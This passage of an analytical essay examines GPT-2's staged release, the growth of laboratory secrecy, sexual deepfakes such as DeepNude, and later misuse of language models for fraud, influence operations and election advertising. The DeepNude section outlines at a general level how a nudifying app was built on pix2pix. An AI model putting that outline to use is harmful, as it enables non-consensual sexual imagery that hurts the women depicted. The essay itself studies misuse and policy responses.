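Howard doubled this to about $100,000 to allow for trial and error. A group willing to wait ten months could instead train the model on its own machine with eight processors, bought for about $20,000. Howard thought the most likely serious abuser was a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign. These prices would exclude small organisations but not such a government, and everyone else would have fewer defences and know less about what the model could do.

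Howard wrote the case for release because he thought few people had made it carefully, but he was not convinced by it and said he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model. He welcomed a couple of months' warning before others had it. Publishing it without notice reminded him of a zero-day attack, which exploits a software flaw before anyone has had time to prepare.

Defenders replied that OpenAI could give researchers access to the model without releasing it to everyone. Eric Zelikman, who answered Zhang in The Gradient, wanted OpenAI to give the model to some non-profit institutions under contract for specific research. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, also proposed releasing the full model to academics, though it criticised OpenAI for endangering the field's open norms.

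OpenAI did share GPT-2, but narrowly. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, reports that OpenAI offered a University of Washington team a demonstration of a middle-sized version, without its weights or any control over how it picked words. The team built its own generator, Grover, instead. The Brown University students who replicated GPT-2 had also wanted to study it but had not been given access. The restriction therefore helped cause the replications that undermined it. This is the critics' best evidence, because it counts against the staged release even for someone who cares only about preventing misuse.

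The following year, OpenAI's API let researchers query GPT-3 without having a copy of it, which removed part of the conflict. A 2026 open letter, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison and not signed by Anthropic, still argued that only published weights let a broad community examine a model and find its vulnerabilities.

### What journalists were given

Researchers also resented hearing about the full model from reporters. The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator* quotes Matt Gardner, who wrote on Twitter that he knew of no researcher who had seen it before the announcement, although journalists had. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library, was among those who called the affair a publicity stunt.

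Zachary Lipton (2019), a machine learning researcher, wrote on his blog, Approximately Correct, that OpenAI had probably "deliberately orchestrated the media rollout" of GPT-2. He took the risk seriously, having trained networks in 2015 to write product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But he thought GPT-2 was good, ordinary work that any of dozens of laboratories might have produced within a month or two, so he could not see what OpenAI achieved by withholding it. Lipton also blamed journalists, who he said were under pressure to produce more stories and relied on the blogs of famous laboratories, which let the laboratories shape what the public heard.

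Shevlane's interviews support the charge that OpenAI planned its message. A senior staff member, whom he calls Cameron, said that while GPT-2 was in development in 2018, the staff were asking people whether "deep fakes for text" were something to worry about. The staff were therefore using the comparison with deepfakes before any newspaper printed it, and it helped them think about the danger as well as explain it. In January 2019 they read a Google post that described a related model and listed writing long, realistic articles as an exciting application. Cameron recalled thinking, "We should try and frame this."

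According to that account, OpenAI was motivated by safety, though the account comes from someone defending his own decision. Because the laboratory was moving away from non-profit status and raising capital that year, onlookers suspected a financial motive, which is compatible with a concern for safety.

OpenAI's defenders answered that researchers could not deal with misuse alone, so governments and the public had to hear about it too. Howard thought academics who dismissed GPT-2 as nothing special had missed the point, since every layperson he spoke to was amazed. Shevlane adds that some resentment was unavoidable, because a laboratory that warns of a dangerous new capability also announces that it built something new and powerful, which competitors hear as a boast. None of these arguments justifies letting reporters try the full model before outside specialists did.

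OpenAI was quieter about GPT-3. It published what Cameron called "a really big, dull paper" in May 2020, without a blog post. The model still became famous that July, when early API users began sharing what it could do.

### Warnings that prove false

One researcher quoted by Shevlane compared overstating AI's abilities to running up credit card debt that the industry would have to repay. Another, writing in 2020 about AI in general, warned against crying wolf. If all researchers share the public's trust, one laboratory's exaggeration reduces that trust for all of them.

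Whether OpenAI had exaggerated depended partly on the test. Researchers score language models by perplexity, which measures how badly the real next word surprises the model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

A model with a perplexity of 17 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 17 words. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored 17.48, and the previous best was 18.3. One researcher joked on Twitter that a drop of 0.8 had apparently made the model dangerous. Zelikman pointed instead to LAMBADA, a test of predicting words from a long passage, on which perplexity had fallen from 99 to 8.6. People score between 1 and 2. LAMBADA is the more relevant test because a fake article has to stay on its subject, but neither result shows that the model would deceive readers or be useful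 enough for abusers to bother using it.

Robert Monarch, who had worked on language technology and disaster response, wrote in *Should I Open-Source My Model?* (2019) that OpenAI could have tested in a couple of days whether software could distinguish GPT-2's text from human writing. It could also have tried other languages, since fake news circulates in hundreds of them. He suggested that OpenAI state exactly what it expected to achieve by withholding the model, for example that doing so would stop most lone trolls but not a large, state-sponsored team. He still thought OpenAI was right to make a deliberate decision instead of following custom.

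A precise warning also does less damage if nothing happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the public thinks a laboratory is equally likely to be careful or alarmist. Harm follows 60 per cent of a careful laboratory's warnings and 10 per cent of an alarmist's. After one warning without harm, the probability that the laboratory is careful falls from 50 per cent to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 31\%$$

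The public's confidence in the next warning drops from 35 to 25 per cent. Suppose instead that the laboratory had warned only of a small risk, so that harm follows 10 per cent of a careful laboratory's warnings and 2 per cent of an alarmist's. The same absence of harm then lowers the probability that the laboratory is careful only from 50 to 48 per cent.

OpenAI wrote that it was unsure of its decision, so its defenders can say that it gave the modest warning, but far more people saw the strong one in the headlines. OpenAI's staff had also expected mockery. Cameron told Shevlane that publication norms had to start changing "when it will seem like a big joke", or the field would not be ready five years later, when those norms would matter. None of these critics measured whether people came to trust later warnings less, but commentators did bring up GPT-2 again in 2026, when Anthropic restricted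 Claude Mythos Preview.

### Safety and commercial secrecy

Long before GPT-2, OpenAI's leaders expected the organisation to become less open. In 2016 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Elon Musk, then one of its backers, that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. OpenAI later published the email during a dispute with Musk. Openness had also served the organisation's interests. VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI’s emails with Elon Musk* quotes Sutskever as saying in the same email that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

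GPT-3 and GPT-4 are better examples of commercial secrecy than GPT-2, whose full weights OpenAI published within nine months. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through its API. Shevlane points out that a company needs the same control over a model to charge customers as to cut off abusers. Outsiders therefore cannot infer OpenAI's motive from the arrangement. OpenAI's 98-page report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (Schmidt, 2023) quotes the report's stated reason, "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. As critics had feared, the report did not separate the details that might help an abuser from those that would only help a competitor.

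Sutskever said of the original commitment to openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." He gave safety as a reason, but Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI’s Open-Source Policy* reports that OpenAI's first priority in keeping the model closed was to stay ahead of competitors.

The reported motive at Google DeepMind was commercial. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report, based on seven current and former scientists, that the company had tightened its vetting of papers to protect its lead. Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) says the rules included a six-month embargo on some papers and a requirement for several approvals. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company barred some papers altogether. Sherwood News' *Google’s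 DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, the company had held back work showing Google's models performing worse and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's.

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, had left DeepMind a month earlier. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become much harder, and that DeepMind's leadership did not share his belief that research on flaws in machine learning should be open by default. He did not say that competition was the cause. He was joining Anthropic, which he believed kept its training and product work private but published its safety research, on the principle that safety should not be a competitive advantage.

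Carlini's distinction helps test a laboratory's motive. Worry about misuse gives a laboratory reason to withhold whatever would help an abuser and to explain the danger, but not to suppress an unflattering comparison or put a product on sale before publishing its safety report. Google did the latter with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Fortune also reported that Meta published only a brief account of Llama 4, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

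These cases show that secrecy grew, but they are weak evidence that GPT-2 caused it. The accounts of DeepMind's policy attribute it to competition from companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and a company that admits to protecting its lead does not need to cite safety to justify secrecy.

Commercial interest can also favour openness. In October 2022 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, emailed its board to propose releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email came out in Musk's lawsuit (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Answering questions on Reddit in early 2025, Altman said he thought OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history" about releasing weights (Willison, 2025).

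People who favour withholding some models can accept most of this criticism. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, agreed that open-sourcing had brought substantial net benefits in most software and AI development. They argued only that some highly capable models might soon be too risky to publish, at least at first, and looked for other ways to share them. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" had already asked anyone who restricted publication to explain why publicly. The GPT-4 report gave a reason, but it was too general for anyone to check.

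### Jack Clark's reassessment

By 2024 Jack Clark, who had announced and defended the GPT-2 decision as OpenAI's policy director and later co-founded Anthropic, agreed with several of the criticisms. But he thought the team had been right to expect larger models to keep improving, and that every use it had listed, good or bad, had come about.

The misuses that the team predicted had come later than it expected and, Clark thought, had so far mattered less, since "the internet still has integrity". OpenAI had not listed the most disruptive use, which was filling the web with low-grade text to make money.

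Clark thought the team had erred partly because it imagined the abuser as a sort of "evil OpenAI" with the same skills and resources. Few such organisations exist, even among intelligence agencies. Misuse spread once ordinary people had simple interfaces such as ChatGPT, just as abuse of synthetic images had risen after easy tools appeared. He also thought the team had run too few experiments, though its comparison of synthetic news articles with real ones had helped to ground the discussion.

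Clark also blamed the slow release for provoking others to copy GPT-2, but Shevlane's interviews suggest that the Grover and Brown University teams were motivated more by lack of access than by defiance.

More broadly, Clark thought people who predict AI risks have a poor record on when a harm will arrive, how widespread it will be and how severe, which is a serious problem if they use their predictions to justify policy now. He compared them to investors, who can be right about what will happen and still lose money because they are wrong about when. He came to prefer a few measures that would be good in any future over measures designed for a particular one.

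Clark increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI development, make large open models harder to release, or halt development worldwide, because governments seldom give up powers once they have them. As a warning, he cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which seems to have discouraged reactor building. He also thought that people who demand drastic measures underestimate how much opposition they create. He did not rule out regulation, and thought significant action might be necessary if AI kept improving as he expected. But he was not sure that anyone had properly weighed the liberty and opportunity that would be lost.

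Clark still stood by one recommendation from the February 2019 announcement, though he had forgotten it was there. It was that governments should monitor AI's spread and social effects more systematically and measure how its capabilities progress. He had since argued for third-party testing and for more funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US measurement agency. He wrote that many disputes about AI policy rest on different assumptions about how fast particular capabilities will improve, so better measurement would be useful whoever turned out to be right.

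## The view that the precedents aimed at the wrong harm

The argument over GPT-2 was mostly about how much a laboratory should publish. Some critics asked whom the new caution was supposed to protect. They thought researchers, politicians and journalists had prepared for skilled propagandists who would deceive voters. Meanwhile, deepfakes were mostly hurting women, whose faces people put into sexual images with free or cheap software.

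In June 2019, Motherboard's *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman* complained that the media and politicians had focused on disinformation since 2017, although the most devastating use of deepfakes had always been against women. In *The deeper danger of deepfakes*, an opinion piece for the New York Daily News, Paris (2019) wrote that these cases got less attention because the targets were not powerful people.

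### Harm that does not depend on deception

OpenAI's list of misuses for GPT-2 did not mention sexual images, but a text generator cannot make them. The guidance by Ovadya and Whittlestone is a fairer test of this view because it covered synthetic media generally. They mentioned that people were using face swaps to harass journalists and cited a newspaper article about fake pornography, but did not say that the images were sexual. Their main example was disinformation, and the outside experts they suggested for mapping the risks of synthetic media were misinformation researchers. However, they listed consent among their safeguards and wanted the field to learn from people its work had affected, so researchers could have applied their advice to sexual abuse.

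The choice of example matters because the two harms need different remedies. In 2020 Hwang predicted that custom deepfakes by technically sophisticated groups would become the greater threat, and that detection could keep crude ones "largely at bay". That is reasonable for disinformation, which loses much of its force once people know it is fake, but a sexual image can hurt someone even if every viewer knows it is fake. *How Do Deepfakes Do Harm?* (Zong, 2019) had already distinguished harm by misinformation, which depends on viewers believing a video is real, from harm by misrepresentation.

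Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, made the same point about later policy. They criticised guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for relying on labels, watermarks and detectors, which suit political fakes and fraud. Many programs for making sexual deepfakes already stamp the results as fake. Ding and Suresh cited a study in which people judged pornographic deepfakes no less wrong when they were labelled as fictional.

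Political and sexual harm also overlap, because sexual fakes can drive women out of public debate even if they deceive no voters. New America's *A Weapon Against Women in Politics* treats such fakes as a threat to women's participation in democracy. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) mentions a search that found sexual fakes of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women.

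### DeepNude

An anonymous programmer who called himself Alberto put DeepNude online on 23 June 2019. The program took about 30 seconds to alter a photograph of a clothed woman so that she appeared naked. It ran on an ordinary computer and required no technical skill. The free version covered part of the picture with a large watermark. The $50 version had only a "FAKE" stamp in the corner, which a user could crop out. Motherboard tested it on dozens of photographs and got passable results from clear, well-lit pictures of women in bikinis, but many others came out distorted. When the reporters tried a photograph of a man, the program gave him female genitals. Alberto had trained it on more than 10,000 nude photographs, all of women, because nude photographs of women were easier to find.

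Alberto told Motherboard that he based the program on pix2pix, the open-source system that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2017. Pix2pix is a GAN trained on pairs of pictures, such as an outline and the finished object, so its generator starts from a picture instead of random noise. He had learned that GANs could turn a daytime photograph into a night-time one, and realised that the same method might turn a clothed body into a naked one. He split the work among several networks, which located the clothes, masked them, predicted the anatomy underneath and drew the result.

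After Motherboard published its report on 26 June, so many people tried to download the program that its website crashed. Alberto withdrew the program the next day. BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down* quotes the announcement: "The probability that people will misuse it is too high." Buyers would get refunds, but their copies would still work.

Within a week, according to The Register's *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019), hundreds of people were sharing cracked copies of the paid version. One group looking for it on Discord had more than 20,000 members. Programmers had fixed bugs, removed the watermarks and posted their own versions on GitHub. GitHub banned the copies, but they kept spreading elsewhere (Thalen, *GitHub bans copies of 'DeepNude' app that undresses women in photos*). In mid-July Poynter (2019) described a 27-year-old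 in Singapore, called Rose in the local press, who had found an old photograph of herself on a sex forum, altered to make her look naked.

The press coverage had both stopped the app and advertised it. Columbia Journalism Review's *After DeepNude, ideas for more conscientious coverage of synthetic media* (2019) reported that some readers accused Motherboard of making an obscure program famous. Motherboard's reporter, Samantha Cole, had expected the story to make platforms act, and it did. The publicity was the kind of attention hazard that Ovadya and Whittlestone had in mind.

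### What a publication norm could have changed

Alberto was selling a product and had no conference or journal to satisfy, so a publication or release norm could have affected DeepNude mainly through pix2pix. The Berkeley researchers would have had to foresee this use of a method that also coloured black-and-white photographs. A nine-month delay like GPT-2's would have ended before DeepNude appeared. *Disrupting Image-Translation-Based DeepFake Algorithms with Adversarial Attacks* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that anyone could recreate the app with pix2pix or similar systems such as CycleGAN, so other groups would have had to withhold their work too.

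Still, Alberto was not an expert. He had begun studying the basics of AI about two years earlier, and a paper without working code might have stopped or slowed him. His excuse was, "If I don't do it, someone else will do it in a year." If he was right, stopping him would have given women one more year without such an app. That is a real benefit, but withholding pix2pix would also have delayed everyone who used it for harmless work.

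Distributing DeepNude differently might have achieved more. After installation, the program downloaded its 2.1-gigabyte trained model to each user's computer. Alberto's team later closed the online store that held the model files, but the pirated copies already included them. If the team had kept the model on a server and processed customers' photographs there, closing the server would have shut down the program for everyone. API access has this advantage only if the owner wants to stop, and many later "nudifying" services have been commercial businesses that don't want to.

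DeepNude also put a visible mark on its pictures, which was one of the recommended safeguards. Pirates removed the mark within days, but even intact it would have done little for the women pictured. Requiring their consent would have addressed the harm directly, but DeepNude's selling point was that it needed only a photograph of the woman.

### What open-source developers felt able to control

Much of the face-swapping software came from open-source projects whose volunteers worked in public. For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed 11 people from one of these projects, including developers, moderators and users. All were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, with a median of seven years' programming experience and two years' experience with AI. The project's first leader had copied the original face-swapping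 code from Reddit. The researchers chose the project because it had publicly condemned non-consensual pornography, and its forums banned anyone who even discussed sexual content.

One leader of the open-source deepfake project said, "We've got very limited control." The project used the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone run the program for any purpose, a principle that free software advocates call Freedom 0. Anyone who distributes a modified version must use the same license. Developers had discussed adding a filter against pornography or a hidden watermark, but many saw no point because a user could delete either from the code. One leader feared that restrictions would drive people to a copy of the project that had no rules. Many developers also thought deepfakes would spread whatever they did, and some compared their program to paint or Photoshop, whose makers nobody blames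 for what customers do.

They were partly responsible for their own helplessness, since a leader who complained about the licence had helped to choose it. Another participant disagreed that restrictions were useless. He said that people who want pornography mostly "just want the end result" and are not interested in how the software works, so a filter would stop many of them even if good programmers could remove it. Defenders of cautious release use the same argument to justify delay.

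The leaders relied mainly on refusing to help. They banned people who asked how to make pornographic deepfakes, which mattered because the software was hard to use. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of later abuse on the forum 4chan, describes the face-swapping tools of that period as requiring substantial technical expertise. The critics' picture of simple tools therefore fits DeepNude better than early face swaps. Despite the bans, users who kept quiet about their purpose could still get help. One leader sometimes saw from crash reports that people were making pornography and took no action, because the reports helped him improve the program.

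Outside pressure had more effect on the project. Google had removed it from search results, and GitHub had put its page behind a login. A project leader then deleted pornographic material from its discussions and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub had made a condition for lifting the restriction.

Widder and colleagues distinguished harms that come from faults in a program from harms that come from its use. Open code lets outsiders find faults, such as the cryptocurrency-mining software that someone had hidden in a rival face-swapping app, but it doesn't show them what users do with a program that works properly. The researchers thought much advice on ethical AI assumed that developers can control, or at least foresee, how people will use their software. Staged release depends on the same assumption, which fails once the weights are public. The study's 11 volunteers came from an unusually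 scrupulous project and were describing their own conduct, so developers elsewhere probably tried less hard to prevent abuse.

### Crude edits and the problem of distribution

Other critics thought the precedents were poorly aimed even at disinformation. In *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, Paris and Donovan reviewed decades of doctored recordings and concluded that deceiving people had never required advanced technology. They coined the term "cheap fake" for a deception made with ordinary editing software or none at all, such as slowing a video down, hiring a lookalike, or presenting footage of one event as another.

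In May 2019 someone slowed a video of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she appeared drunk. Good Morning America reported that one version on Facebook had more than 2.5 million views. After fact-checkers rated it false, Facebook said it was "heavily reducing its distribution" but left it online. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake* cites an NPR report that deepfakes were largely absent from the 2020 presidential election because crude edits worked well enough.

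If a lie is already easy to make, propagandists have more trouble getting people to see it than producing it. In *About That Pelosi Video*, Citron gave the example of a 2016 rumour that Hillary Clinton was seriously ill. It began on the fringes of the internet, where a contributor to the conspiracy website Infowars promoted it in a YouTube video. It then spread through right-wing media to Fox News, where Donald Trump's adviser Rudy Giuliani told viewers to look for the videos themselves. None of this required machine learning, so a laboratory could not have prevented it by withholding a model.

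This argument is convincing for a single video meant for a mass audience, but weaker for the varied fake comments that Eric Zelikman feared from text generators. It also does not apply to sexual abuse. One picture sent to a woman's colleagues can do serious damage without a large audience, so it matters a great deal how easily people can make such pictures. Alberto argued that Photoshop could already do what DeepNude did. But Motherboard estimated that even a skilled editor would need several minutes for each picture, and most people who might want to humiliate an acquaintance lack that skill. Critics who say that production hardly matters are therefore asking for something different from critics who want better control of nudifying tools.

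### The reply, and what critics wanted from researchers

Defenders can reply that research norms were never meant to replace laws, platform rules or controls on payment. Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote that they did not consider release practices "the main or even necessarily the most important component" of preventing misuse. They thought the choice of what to research was also crucial.

The critics' own work supports this reply. Ding and colleagues identified 11 kinds of technology behind sexual deepfakes, from training datasets and models to search engines, app stores and payment processors. Publication norms directly affect only a few of them. The tools changed greatly between the Reddit videos of 2017 and the sexualised pictures that users made with the chatbot Grok in 2025, but women remained the main targets. Ding and colleagues compared the response to whack-a-mole, because a new app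 soon replaces each one that closes. None of these critics has shown that work on publication norms diverted effort from protecting women, though the focus on disinformation did influence which safeguards people proposed.

Code-hosting sites are used for both research and abuse. GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) proposed banning projects designed to make non-consensual intimate imagery or disinformation. In the public discussion, *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, GitHub staff said that general-purpose image generators would remain welcome. One commenter objected that people commonly used those for deepfakes too. GitHub asked the developer of DeepFaceLab, a popular face-swapping program, to remove links to a site that hosted deepfake pornography. He replied that he would offer his next improvement only to "VIP customers",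 and that driving such work underground would leave detectors with nothing to train on.

According to GitHub's *Synthetic media and AI tools*, the company now judges a project by how its makers configure and market it, what they link to and what support they give. Such a rule can distinguish DeepNude from pix2pix, unlike a rule about publishing the underlying method.

The critics wanted researchers to change their own work. Hany Farid, the forensics expert, told Motherboard that academics had to think harder about safeguarding their advances, though he also called on platforms and legislators to act. Ding and Suresh wanted anyone designing a safeguard to treat the sexual abuse of adults as a high-risk harm and to check whether the safeguard works on independently made tools. Filters that block certain words in a prompt, for instance, don't work on a program whose only input is a photograph.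 Researchers also control the data they use, and Ding and colleagues noted that some deepfake research had used nude images without consent.

Widder and colleagues pointed to licences that forbid harmful uses. In Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022), Widder acknowledged that the Free Software Foundation opposes even a licence that forbids torture, because it thinks nobody could enforce it. Paris and Donovan wanted the groups most at risk to help decide what counts as evidence, rather than leaving this to a few technical experts.

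Yeh and colleagues responded to DeepNude by looking for ways to alter a photograph to disrupt programs that might digitally undress the person in it. This could protect pictures treated before they are posted, but not those already online, and it leaves prevention to the women in the photographs. Ding and Suresh made a similar complaint about laws that require platforms to remove images, because a victim must first find and report each one.

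## What misuse of synthetic media followed

By late 2026 there were seven years of misuse to help judge whether the caution of 2019 was aimed at the wrong harm, though the evidence is uneven. Companies that run models on their own servers can see what customers ask for, and researchers can count advertisements or downloads, but hardly anyone can see what people do with models they run on their own computers.

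### Whether readers believed GPT-2

The Cornell researchers with early access to GPT-2 tested the fear that readers would mistake its text for real news. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) described three experiments on whether people believed the model's stories, how party loyalty affected their belief, and how much the model's size mattered.

The first experiment in *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020) used a New York Times report in which North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations protested at the American seizure of a cargo ship. GPT-2 was given the opening sentence or two and wrote the rest. According to the appendix, the researchers recruited 501 people for the 355-million-parameter model, 507 for the 774-million model and 504 for the full model, all through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each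 person read one version, rated its credibility on a four-point scale and said whether they would share it. They also answered questions about North Korea before and after reading.

The researchers chose the stories by hand, because a propagandist would do the same. They threw out text that had bad grammar or factual errors or strayed off topic, such as a story that mentioned "Kimi Jong Un" and drifted into Easter cakes. The experiment therefore measured what a person and the model could do together. But the selection was not very strict. Two of the three stories they kept for the smallest model contain mistakes that the appendix lists as typical faults, including, in one story, a congressman who chairs a committee that does not exist.

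OpenAI reported in its August 2019 post that 72 per cent of one group had found a GPT-2 story credible, compared with 83 per cent for the real article. The researchers wrote in an article for Brookings that readers could spot errors of grammar or fact in the generated text and still conclude that the story was authentic.

Larger models produced more credible text, but the gains shrank with size. OpenAI's November post reported Cornell's credibility scores as 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. Each step roughly doubled the model's size, but the first added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. The first experiment alone is a poor guide to the effect of size, because the researchers surveyed a different group for each model and always gave the smallest model two sentences to start from, while the larger ones sometimes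 got one.

Kreps and colleagues concluded that people were largely unable to tell the machine's text from a person's, but that reading it did little to change their views on policy. The second result was reassuring, although it came from single short news stories about foreign affairs. More than half the people in the first experiment had college degrees, compared with about a third of American adults, so they were not especially easy to mislead. OpenAI had supplied the model under a non-disclosure agreement and employed Brundage, a co-author, but the paper's main finding did not make the company's decision to publish the model look good.

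Stronger models produced text that was harder to recognise as machine-written. In OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, people correctly identified short news articles by the largest model 52 per cent of the time, barely above chance, compared with 86 per cent for articles by a deliberately bad control model.

Stronger models could also persuade readers. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) showed 8,221 Americans either real articles from covert foreign campaigns or articles that GPT-3 had written on the same claims. The share who agreed with the claim was 24.4 per cent among people who read nothing, 47.4 per cent among those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 per cent among those who read GPT-3's version. The result probably differs from Cornell's because the propaganda was written to persuade, while the news story about a ship was not.

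Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss politics with 19 models. Post-training and prompting affected a model's persuasiveness more than its size did, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. All these experiments paid people to read or talk, whereas a propagandist has to find readers first.

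### Spam and fraud

OpenAI got its first large body of evidence about real abuse from GPT-3, which it had offered through its API since June 2020. By March 2022, the company had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse the model. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (Brundage et al., 2022) reports that the abuse often took different forms from those OpenAI had feared most. The company had built its rules and monitoring around misleading political content, but found people using GPT-3 to advertise dubious medical products or role-play racist fantasies. It was slow to act in some of these cases because it had no clear policy on them.

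OpenAI had also capped how much text GPT-3 could write at once, because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. In a pilot study, though, the cap had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater danger. Eric Zelikman had raised a similar worry in 2019 when he wrote about fake comments.

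This is the most direct test of the 2019 list of misuses, which anticipated spam fairly well but set the wrong priorities. But "hundreds" is hard to interpret, because OpenAI did not break the number down by type or say how many customers it had. For most of those two years, people also had to join a waiting list before they could use the API, so anyone planning a serious crime had good reason to go elsewhere.

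Fraudsters later adopted chatbots. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* describes a romance scam run from Cambodia that lured young men in Indonesia through a fake dating agency. The operators entered some of the messages into ChatGPT by hand and left others to automated chatbots, which kept the conversations going until the men paid. OpenAI closed the accounts. A few months earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had described Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to help with phishing and malware.

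The fear of automated spam and phishing came true within about three years of GPT-2, apparently first through hosted services. Its scale is unknown because these are cases that one company happened to catch, with no total for the victims or the money. Crime statistics do not show the scale either, since victims usually cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote the message.

### Influence campaigns

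OpenAI had studied covert political influence more than any other misuse, but for years little of it was visible. The company published its first report on such campaigns in May 2024. Michigan Public (2024) reported that groups in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used OpenAI's tools to write comments in several languages, invent names and biographies for fake accounts, draw cartoons and debug code.

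According to The Decoder, some of the groups generated replies to their own posts to make them look popular, but none attracted much real engagement. OpenAI rated every campaign's impact at 2 or lower on a scale that goes up to 6.

In October 2026 OpenAI reported its first campaigns with a high rating. A Russian operation in Latin America scored 5 and an Iranian one scored 4 (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

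The Russian operators worked through a supposed think tank called the Social Research Center, which they seem to have controlled through an invented woman named Mia Clark. It had real employees in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they worked for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, notes that much of what it published was these employees' original research and not AI-generated. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and to write scripts for fake recordings. In one, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In another, released during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, an employee of the state water company seemed to say that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The Bolivian government had to deny the claim.

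The Iranian operators pitched articles to editors under the names of at least seven invented journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million followers on Facebook. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, draft the pitches, and write batches of social media comments in English and Persian. Hardly anybody liked or answered the comments.

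People had feared comments like these from GPT-2, but the comments failed. The parts of the operations that succeeded needed patience, staff and editors who could be fooled. OpenAI wrote that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". A Russian campaign that it had exposed in August followed the same pattern. *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026) describes a fake institute with its own index of national "sovereignty", but no striking deepfakes or armies of bots. Digital Watch reported that OpenAI also found that the impact of posts from Rybar, a Russian network, depended more on the accounts' reach and coordination. That supports the critics who said in 2019 that distribution was the hard part.

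Some of the October evidence is weak because it consists of the Russian operators' boasts. They mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, whom they had reason to impress, and in these reports they took credit for false stories in the news. Fact-checkers and official denials confirm that at least some of the stories spread. Nobody has shown how many people believed them. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, still treats it as an open question whether AI-assisted foreign campaigns change public opinion.

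OpenAI also sees only the part of an operation that uses its models. In most cases it did not see the Russian operators use them to create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), so they either wrote it themselves or used other tools. By 2025 OpenAI had noticed that people were combining models from several companies. One campaign, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed meant for other companies' video generators. DiResta mentions Iranian state propagandists who used Anthropic's Claude. A group that ran an open-weight model on its own machines would not appear in any company's report. Hosted services dominate the public record of influence campaigns, but this may only be because their providers monitor how they are used.

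### Elections

Politicians in 2018 and 2019 mostly imagined a foreign government releasing a convincing fake video days before a vote. By the American midterm elections of November 2026, deepfakes of candidates were common, but the best-documented ones came from the candidates' opponents, who paid to broadcast them.

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted advertisements made at least partly with AI. In May it had found 33, with about $20 million spent on showing them. By early September it had found 164, with just under $80 million spent. By 11 October the totals were 220 advertisements and more than $137 million, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. The group had detected less than $50,000 of such spending in the whole 2024 campaign. After the election, Deck (2026), in *Political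 campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported total spending of $187 million and attributed 90 per cent of the advertisements to Republican-affiliated groups.

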